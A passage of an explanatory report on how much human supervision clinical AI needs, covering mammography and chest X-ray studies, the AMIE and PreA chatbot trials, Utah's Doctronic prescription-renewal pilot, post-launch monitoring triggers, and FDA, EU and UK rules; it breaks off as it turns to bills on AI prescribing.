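In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, comes closer to testing AI alone. It found that AI by itself was on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI was an independent third reader alongside two radiologists, who couldn't see its results. The figure for AI alone was therefore calculated from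 what would have happened if AI had been the only reader. It is still better evidence than most retrospective studies provide, because mammograms that only the AI found suspicious also went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists could follow them up.

MASAI allows a rough estimate of how many cancers screening would miss if no radiologist read the mammograms of women who scored 1 to 9. In the earlier retrospective studies, 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that also held for the 262 cancers in MASAI's control group, 26 to 34 of them were in women who would have scored 1 to 9. Screening would have missed these cancers, or about one for every 1,400 to 1,800 women with those scores. If a reading takes one minute, a radiologist would have to read for 23 to 31 hours to find each one.

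Many screening programmes would consider that time worthwhile. The examinations with the lowest scores presumably include even fewer cancers, so a programme that wanted to try AI alone could start with those.

### AMIE in a working clinic

AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, is the basis of g-AMIE, which doctors supervised in a simulation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history and then told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

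Supervision was extremely close. One of seven physicians watched each conversation live over a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. Unlike in review before action, AMIE's messages reached the patient without approval, but afterwards the physician corrected with the patient any errors they had noticed.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, or to correct a date that AMIE had got wrong. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and the first diagnosis listed was right for 55.

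None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be up to 3%. The researchers also replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, so each model was tested in only 50, and the upper bound for each is about 6%. These bounds assume that the supervisors noticed every problem.

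The patients were also easier cases than an unsupervised chatbot would have to handle. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. AMIE therefore never had to send anyone to an emergency department, a task ChatGPT Health did badly. Patients knew that someone was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

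Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which was which. Ratings for safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly, but the doctors' plans were rated more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison favoured the doctors, who could examine the patient and had AMIE's summary. The raters marked AMIE's plan down for safety in 2 of 98 cases and the doctors' plans in none. That difference could easily be chance, but with only 98 cases, the true rate of unsafe AMIE plans could be as high as 7%. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the study doesn't show what would happen if someone acted on them.

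### AMIE's confidence was no guide

The study also measured AMIE's self-assessment. AMIE keeps a running list of diagnoses with a probability for each, and the researchers compared these probabilities between the 55 conversations in which its top diagnosis was right and the other 43. Its confidence rose during the conversation in both groups, and its uncertainty at the end did not differ significantly between them. Asking more questions improved the diagnosis only in the conversations where its top diagnosis was right.

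If a clinic had let AMIE end conversations whenever its confidence was high, AMIE would therefore have ended them about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The clinic also could not have used AMIE's confidence to choose which patients needed a closer look. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy.

With only 98 cases, the study could have missed a weak signal. For a sample this size, the margin of error on an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.12, so the true AUC could be around 0.62, the level at which selective review became worthwhile in the earlier example. The study would almost certainly have detected a signal as good as GPT-5.5's on MetaMedQA, which had an AUC of 0.82. Gemini 2.5 is now well behind the leading models, and newer models may do better.

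### Randomised trials of chatbots

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, took a history from patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, with a staff member's help, or not at all, and analysed 2,069 of them.

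Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, so the net saving was a little over a minute. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the reports far more useful than the usual ones, which gave only age and sex.

Results were the same with and without staff help, which Tao and colleagues take as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously. However, the staff member's help was in using the chatbot, and a specialist still saw every patient and made every decision. The trial therefore shows that patients can give PreA a history without staff help, but it does not show that PreA can safely diagnose them without a specialist.

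Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists were copying PreA's reports. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of specialists who had received the reports from those of specialists who had not, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But if a specialist adopted a wrong suggestion in one case out of 50, the classifier would probably not detect it. The trial's main outcomes were time, communication and coordination, so it can't show whether shorter consultations led to more missed diagnoses.

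Other randomised studies do not compare reduced supervision with ordinary care. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people described their symptoms to one of five AI agents. Everyone used an AI, so the study can compare ways of interviewing but not an AI with ordinary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya in which clinicians received a language model's advice but still led every consultation. The trial therefore tested added help rather than reduced supervision.

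*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean and colleagues, reports a trial in which people using a language model did no better than a control group. The 1,298 participants worked through invented scenarios rather than their own illnesses. Those with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The models were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, so current models may give clearer explanations.

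Some chatbots have replied to patients first, with people reviewing the replies afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues describe two. A physician must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes. Therabot's staff monitored all its replies and contacted patients after an inappropriate one. Both chatbots reportedly needed few interventions. However, a review within 15 minutes may still come too late if a chatbot has wrongly advised a patient to take another tablet.

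Google is running a larger, nationwide randomised study of conversational AI in virtual care with the US provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Why narrow systems are ahead

The narrow systems have stronger evidence partly because their scope is easy to define. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect one disease in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. A trial could therefore include 198 people with that disease and measure how many the system missed. The 98 patients in the AMIE study had many different complaints, so most diagnoses can only have come up a few times. To test a chatbot on 198 patients for each of 50 common conditions, researchers would need about 9,900 patients, and the results still wouldn't cover any other conditions.

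Excluding topics doesn't fully solve this problem. The AMIE study barred pregnancy-related and mental health complaints, but two of the 114 patients who started wanted to discuss such a complaint rather than the reason recorded for their appointment. The researchers removed them from the study, but an unsupervised chatbot would have had to recognise the excluded complaint itself.

A hospital can more easily restrict what a language model does than what patients tell it. PreA could discuss any symptom, but the only action it could take was to write a report for a specialist. AMIE could suggest diagnoses but could not order tests or prescribe. These limits are few enough to list, and software can enforce them. They give a clinician a chance to intervene before an error leads to a prescription, though they don't make the advice correct.

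### Which trials tested self-assessment

The clinicians working with a system may catch its errors, so a good final outcome doesn't show that the system recognises its doubtful cases. The trials differ in what they can show about this ability.

| Trial | What set the amount of human checking | What researchers learned about self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Image quality | 4% of patients got no result; accepted images still led to 25 missed cases |
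| MASAI | The AI's risk score | Only indirect evidence, from the outcome of the whole process |
| AMIE | Nothing; a physician watched every chat | Confidence did not distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones |
| PreA | Nothing; a specialist saw every patient | Not among the main outcomes |

The score used in MASAI also only ranks mammograms, because its makers set it to place about a tenth of them at each level. To decide which mammograms need no reader, a screening programme would have to know how many cancers occur at each level in its own population.

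Researchers could directly test whether human review is needed when a system is confident by randomly assigning only those cases to review or no review. Any difference in outcomes would then come from the missing review, not from better detection in other cases. For mammograms scoring 1 to 9, such a trial would probably have to be at least as large as MASAI, because a reader finds cancer in only about one in 1,600 of them. A trial on prescription renewals could be much smaller if the system's errors are more common and are discovered within days.

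## Systems working with little supervision in practice

In December 2025 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions, the first of its kind in the United States, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary renewals. But the state has published the contract, its dispute with the medical board and some of the data, so readers can check how a plan to loosen supervision in stages has worked out.

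### How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the system under a 12-month agreement that it and the state signed in October 2025. The system may renew about 190 common medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the agreement, describes these steps:

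1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician.
3. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, and recent changes in her health. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
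4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to Doctronic's doctors.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The system must also escalate when a case is too complex or when the patient may have a complication from the drug, though the agreement doesn't give the thresholds. If the software can't read the label or match the name on it, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a doctor.

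Doctors review the system's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

A draft state bill of November 2026 would exclude sampling, and any check made after the output reaches the patient, from "meaningful review", so neither phase two nor phase three would qualify. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that systems supervised in these ways could then operate only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's.

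### Counts, pass marks and the current phase

The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, but Axios and Nonalgorithmic report that the 250 applies to each group of medicines. If they are right, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 cases in phase one and 9,000 in phase two, because the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes.

Counting by group is the safer interpretation, since a clean record with allergy tablets is no evidence about blood thinners. But a group's record can include too few renewals of a risky drug to show whether the AI handles that drug safely. The cardiovascular class includes cholesterol tablets as well as chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the body's salt balance. If only 10 of 250 error-free cardiovascular renewals were for chlorthalidone, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26%.

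The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass marks. In phase one, Doctronic must report how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two can begin, but it gave no figure either, so doctors agreeing with the AI 90% of the time could count as a pass or a fail depending on who decides.

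The approval rate is a particularly poor guide because it rises both when the system gets better at handling difficult requests and when it gets careless. More importantly, none of the benchmarks measures how many of the unsafe requests the system passed to a doctor. Phase three would rely on this ability, since doctors would no longer see most of the cases the system didn't pass on.

The pilot has moved much more slowly than early headlines suggested. In January, Fortune (2026) described an AI prescribing with "no doctor required". In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch.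 The original 12 months ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows. The best-known example of autonomous prescribing has therefore operated mostly, and perhaps entirely, with doctors reviewing orders before they take effect.

### The results so far

The fullest figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of that report, the system received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. The company says its results show 97% agreement with doctors and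 no adverse events.

An earlier release from the state seems to conflict with the first of these figures. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Both could be right if most of the 2,317 requests ended before the AI made a recommendation, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up. In that case, fewer than 600 renewals at a 72% approval rate would mean the AI assessed fewer than about 830 requests.

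The 97% agreement with doctors is weak evidence that the AI can identify unsafe requests. If doctors would renew 97 of every 100 requests that remain after the system has escalated the difficult ones, a program that approved all 100 without reading them would also agree with the doctors 97% of the time. A more important measure is how often the AI refused or escalated the requests that doctors thought unsafe. Under its agreement, Doctronic must report separate rates of agreement with doctors for accepted and denied requests, which would help show this.

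The 13 safety disagreements are more informative, especially because two doctors independently reaching the same view makes a mere difference in style less likely. The rate is uncertain because the number of reviewed renewals is unclear:

- If doctors reviewed fewer than 600, the AI made a potentially unsafe decision in more than 2.2% of them.
- If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, the rate was about 0.6%.

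In the earlier worked example, review was worthwhile above an error rate of 1.7%, which lies between these two rates. For a drug that is occasionally fatal, either rate would be far too high to justify stopping review. The 13 cases are also evidence about self-assessment. If the AI had recommended renewal in them, as seems likely, neither its escalation rules nor its assessment of its own uncertainty had caught the problem.

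The absence of adverse events is weak evidence about the AI alone, because doctors approved the renewals before patients received them. The agreement also requires the company to report only harm it becomes aware of, and a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a brief online renewal.

The evidence from before the launch did not concern renewals either. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. A system can be good at choosing a treatment for a sore throat and still fail to notice that the dose a patient has taken for years is no longer right for her.

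About three months into the pilot, the state reported that the disagreements so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards protected typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most benefit measures to later phases.

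Independent evaluation has come late. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which the legal scholar Michelle Mello noted that there was little information on how well the system performed and no plan to evaluate it independently after deployment. Nonalgorithmic reports that by November ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's data for the state. The clinicians could answer several of these questions by publishing how many renewals doctors reviewed and what was wrong in the 13.

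### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after patients could use it, and they wanted people with medical training to review all such proposals before launch. They also argued that a patient who keeps renewing a drug without a proper assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. Perrone reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme.

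The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also said it could change or cancel the pilot if the system did not meet safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the data on agreement and escalation.

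This reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, though the experiments with planted errors suggest that requiring a doctor's approval catches only some mistakes. It doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which no doctor would assess most patients beforehand. If the pilot's safety depends on doctors reading every case, that is a reason to continue the practice in later phases. The state's answer for those phases relies on evidence from phase one, but without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether that evidence is good enough.

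KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes an outside critic who wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to produce usable long-term information. He also worried that moving too fast could turn the public against medical AI. In response to the board, the company pointed to its doctors' review of every prescription in the first phase and promised "continued physician involvement throughout".

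### Data that the system does not see

The deepest disagreement is about what information a system needs before it renews a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but not the patient's blood tests, blood pressure or doctors' notes. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, noted that public materials don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or notes. According to Nonalgorithmic, which quotes their article, they argued that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

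A patient on lisinopril might not know that her last blood test showed a dangerously high potassium level. If the system asks whether she has had her blood test, she will truthfully answer yes. Nothing in the conversation is contradictory or unusual, so the system has no reason to call a doctor. Better self-assessment would help only if the system treated a result it had not seen as missing, whatever the patient said. Doctronic also has a second language model check every conversation, but that model reads the same conversation, so it doesn't have the potassium result either.

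Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection, that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril. This is easier to fix, because many patients own a monitor and could type in a reading.

The state took up the question in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options:

- **Require records.** The AI could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
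- **Encourage records.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option. It argued that ordinary renewals often rely on little information too. Clinicians work through queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may give emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. It also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them have no accessible record, and a strict rule could leave them without their tablets.

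The point about access is strong, because wrongly refusing a renewal can also cause harm, such as a stroke in a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets. The comparison with ordinary practice is weaker, as the memorandum partly concedes. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know her, and changes in test results matter most in long-term illness.

The office's main reason for not requiring records was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to square with the list itself. It includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The memorandum also mentions that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. And it goes on to propose stricter rules, some of which involve blood tests, for several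 medicines that the list had kept:

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal, and call a doctor after any "yes"; see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that; have current blood tests on file |
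| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, see a doctor at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; see a doctor at 90 days |

These rules base the need for a doctor on the drug's risk, whatever the AI's confidence, much as the bowel biopsy proposal sends every abnormal slide to a pathologist. They are probably the most useful part of the memorandum. They don't cover lisinopril, though the case for a recent potassium and kidney test is about as strong for lisinopril as for chlorthalidone. For such drugs, the state could allow one 30-day renewal and require a blood test before the next. Patients could then keep taking their tablets while they arrange the test, and the system would have a result to use in deciding the next renewal.

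### The pilots that followed

Utah has since approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists projects with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The projects announced in October cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Having evaluators from the start is a clear improvement on the Doctronic pilot. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

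KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the acne pilot lets an AI issue a first prescription, though doctors must still review every case. Issuing a first prescription is more demanding than renewing one because the system must diagnose the patient and choose a drug, and nobody knows yet how the patient will react. For a renewal, a clinician has already made those decisions, and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. A good record on renewals would therefore be weak evidence that the same company's system could safely start treatment.

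### Imaging systems that clear patients alone

Autonomous systems are further along in imaging, where several products are allowed to tell a patient or doctor that nothing is wrong. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested it on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The table compares the results with those of two systems discussed earlier, the one in live use at English NHS trusts and the one in the year-long silent trial.

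| System | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Serious misses among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Live use, two NHS trusts | 4,654 | 930 (20%) | 0 |
| Silent trial, five NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 (0.25%) |

The studies defined a serious miss differently, and one miss in 130 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, so readers can't use the table to rank the products.

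ChestLink flagged 99.8% of the critical X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 93.5%. But ChestLink had an easier task, because it only had to recognise that an X-ray was not clearly normal. Its figure was high partly because it also flagged 72% of the X-rays that really were normal. Designing the system to be this cautious is sensible, since a needless referral takes a radiologist a minute or two and a missed tumour may be fatal. But it saves a hospital little work, as a radiologist would still have read 91% of the X-rays in the Danish data.

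DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, does a similar job for skin. It assesses magnified photographs of spots and moles in patients whom GPs have urgently referred for possible skin cancer. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, conditionally recommended it while the health service collects more evidence. One gap in the evidence is how well it works on black and brown skin, where skin cancer is rarer and training images are scarcer.

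Companies that sell such systems often quote the share of all-clears that are correct, which can mislead. In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 referred patients have cancer. If a system clears 403 patients and 3 of them have cancer, 99.3% of its all-clears are correct, but it has missed 5% of the cancers. A hospital needs both figures. A photograph of one mole also can't show a cancer elsewhere on the body. If a GP refers a patient because of a mole on her arm, a dermatologist who examines her may notice a melanoma on her back.

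Good results on these imaging tasks are only a weak argument for autonomous prescribing. The X-ray or photograph contains the evidence the system needs, a biopsy or later scan can often show whether the answer was right, and abnormal findings still go to a specialist. A prescription renewal system depends on what the patient says and on records it may not have, and its mistakes may not become visible for months.

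### How performance changes after launch

A system that can work under looser supervision in January may need closer supervision by June. Its patients may change, for example if a renewal service that began with healthy 40-year-olds becomes popular in nursing homes. Medicine may also change, for example if a new guideline lowers the safe dose of a drug. Both are kinds of drift, in which the system stays the same but becomes less suited to its work. The supplier may also change the system itself.

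Hospitals have usually monitored narrow systems one task at a time, by comparing each program's answers with later diagnoses. This becomes impractical with a language model that does 40 jobs. In 2025, Kellogg and colleagues proposed "capability-based monitoring", which groups the jobs by the abilities they share, such as summarising, reasoning, translating or refusing unsafe requests. They also point out that a general model wasn't trained for one task in one population, so a hospital can't assume that the model's performance will decline as patients change, the way a narrow model's does.

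Suppose a model that summarises hospital notes starts to drop the word "no" from phrases like "no history of bleeding". If the same model interviews patients who want to renew blood thinners, the hospital should check those conversations at once, even if nobody has complained about them. Pooling errors across jobs also reveals problems too rare to notice in any one job. If reviewers read 100 outputs from each of ten jobs and usually find 5 errors in total, 15 errors would be a clear warning, though each job might have only one or two.

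The proposal is a way of organising the work and has not yet been shown to catch problems sooner. It also can't replace checks on individual tasks. For example, a broken connection could stop a model from receiving laboratory results without affecting its reasoning, so tests of its reasoning would miss the fault.

A hospital can spot some warning signs without knowing the right answers. If a renewal system handles 500 requests a month and normally escalates 28% of them, chance alone will usually keep the monthly figure between 24% and 32%. If the figure falls to 20%, the hospital knows within a month that it should investigate. The patients may have become healthier, or the system may have stopped detecting drug interactions.

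### Triggers that restore supervision

A warning is useful only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. The Utah agreement lets the state or the company end the pilot at any time, and the state can demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations. But the agreement sets no numerical threshold for returning the system from phase three to phase two.

A trigger for restoring full review is fairly easy to design. Suppose a system had an error rate of 0.5% when the hospital stopped reviewing every decision, and doctors now check a random sample. The hospital could restore full review whenever they find 6 or more errors in 500 cases. If the error rate is still 0.5%, about 4% of such samples will cause a false alarm. If it has risen to 2%, about 93% will trigger full review, provided the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, that falls to 38%. The hospital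 would therefore need to know what share of errors its doctors notice before it could choose a sensible threshold.

The trigger also works only with enough cases. Utah's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 67 a month. A 10% sample would be six or seven renewals a month, so doctors would need more than six years to read 500. At that volume, sampled review could not detect even a fourfold rise in errors in a reasonable time, and the state would do better to keep reviewing every decision. If the service grew to 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would supply 500 cases each month.

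Each update should trigger its own review. Doctronic's proposal expects regular changes, including updates to guidelines and safety settings, but the agreement's phases depend on a patient count that doesn't restart when the system changes. The company could at least run each new version on the 1,250 cases that doctors will have reviewed in the first two phases. If the new version decides 30 of them differently, doctors would have to read only those 30 before it goes live. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or problems with new kinds of patient, so the new version should also begin with a period of full review. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah draft bill would require hospitals to record which version of each tool they run and whom to tell when it fails, which would help them keep track of updates.

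A company that has planned for sampled review may not have enough doctors to restore full supervision. If a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and a proper review takes five minutes, full review needs about 830 hours a month, or roughly five full-time doctors. Without doctors in reserve, the company will have to pause the service or let reviewers rush, and rushed reviewers are likely to miss the errors that prompted the return to full review. Narrowing the system's scope is often quicker. Taking one drug off the list, as the state proposed for flecainide, requires only enough doctors to see the affected patients, and the rest of the service can continue while someone finds out what went wrong.

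## What laws, professional bodies and patients ask for

US federal law regulates the supervision of clinical AI indirectly, through which software counts as a medical device and what use the FDA has authorised for it. No general federal rule sets how many of an AI's decisions a doctor must check. For example, IDx-DR may report without a specialist because a trial tested it working that way. A device's measured ability therefore affects how much supervision it needs under the law. Its self-assessment has mattered much less, though the FDA is considering a change.

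### Advice that a clinician can check

The FDA regulates only a subset of healthcare AI as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For software that advises clinicians, the boundary comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Such software escapes the device rules if it meets four conditions:

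1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient, such as "no potassium result since March". Of these recommendations, this one is closest to self-assessment. But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no minimum accuracy, so a tool that is right 70% of the time could qualify as well as one that is right 99% of the time.

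The condition also requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis, not that she does so. The FDA recognises automation bias, and it excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician would have no time to check. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Having time to check is not always enough, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

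Whether the FDA considers software a medical device also depends on who receives its advice. The FDA lists an alert about low potassium, shown to a doctor prescribing the heart drug digoxin, as software outside the device rules. A similar alert about high potassium and lisinopril would presumably fall outside them too. If the program advised the patient instead, it would be a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

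In the January 2026 guidance, the FDA also said it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA approval could now reach clinics without it.

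### The FDA's proposed test of confidence

Under its August discussion paper, the FDA would expect more of generative AI that does count as a device. The evidence it expects would increase with how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary.

By this measure, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its ranking.

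One of the paper's ten areas for testing covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and false confidence about outdated or contested information counts as a safety failure. Another area penalises both too much and too little escalation, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital. Companies would set their acceptance criteria in advance, so the strictness of these tests would depend on which criteria the FDA accepts.

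The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies and has argued for this approach since 2024, points out that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for less testing before release, because patients are exposed to the failures that monitoring finds. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the premarket ones appear to fit existing processes. If so, the FDA could relax premarket testing and then lack the authority to require the monitoring meant to make up for it.

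None of this is in force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequence, but RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. In November the agency still planned to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

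For now, the practical way to bring clinical AI to market is still to limit it to a narrow use. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a conversational insulin app, in December 2025. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the public record covers only insulin management in adults with type 2 diabetes.

### The EU and the UK

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human supervision of high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Developers must design these systems so that supervisors can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

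Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It does not require a clinician to approve every output, so it does not rule out products like ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but legislators set no similar rule for medicine.

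Developers must also declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but the Act has no scale that links better accuracy to looser supervision. Nor does it specifically require a system to signal when it may be wrong in a particular case.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028, so manufacturers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet.

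The UK has no equivalent article. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, applies general device law to clinical AI and runs a programme called AI Airlock to work through the regulatory problems of new products with their makers. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In its call for evidence that December, the commission asked, among other things, how to divide responsibility between companies, healthcare providers and individuals.

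### Bills that would let an AI prescribe

Utah let an AI renew prescriptions through a temporary waiver. Two proposals would create a permanent route.

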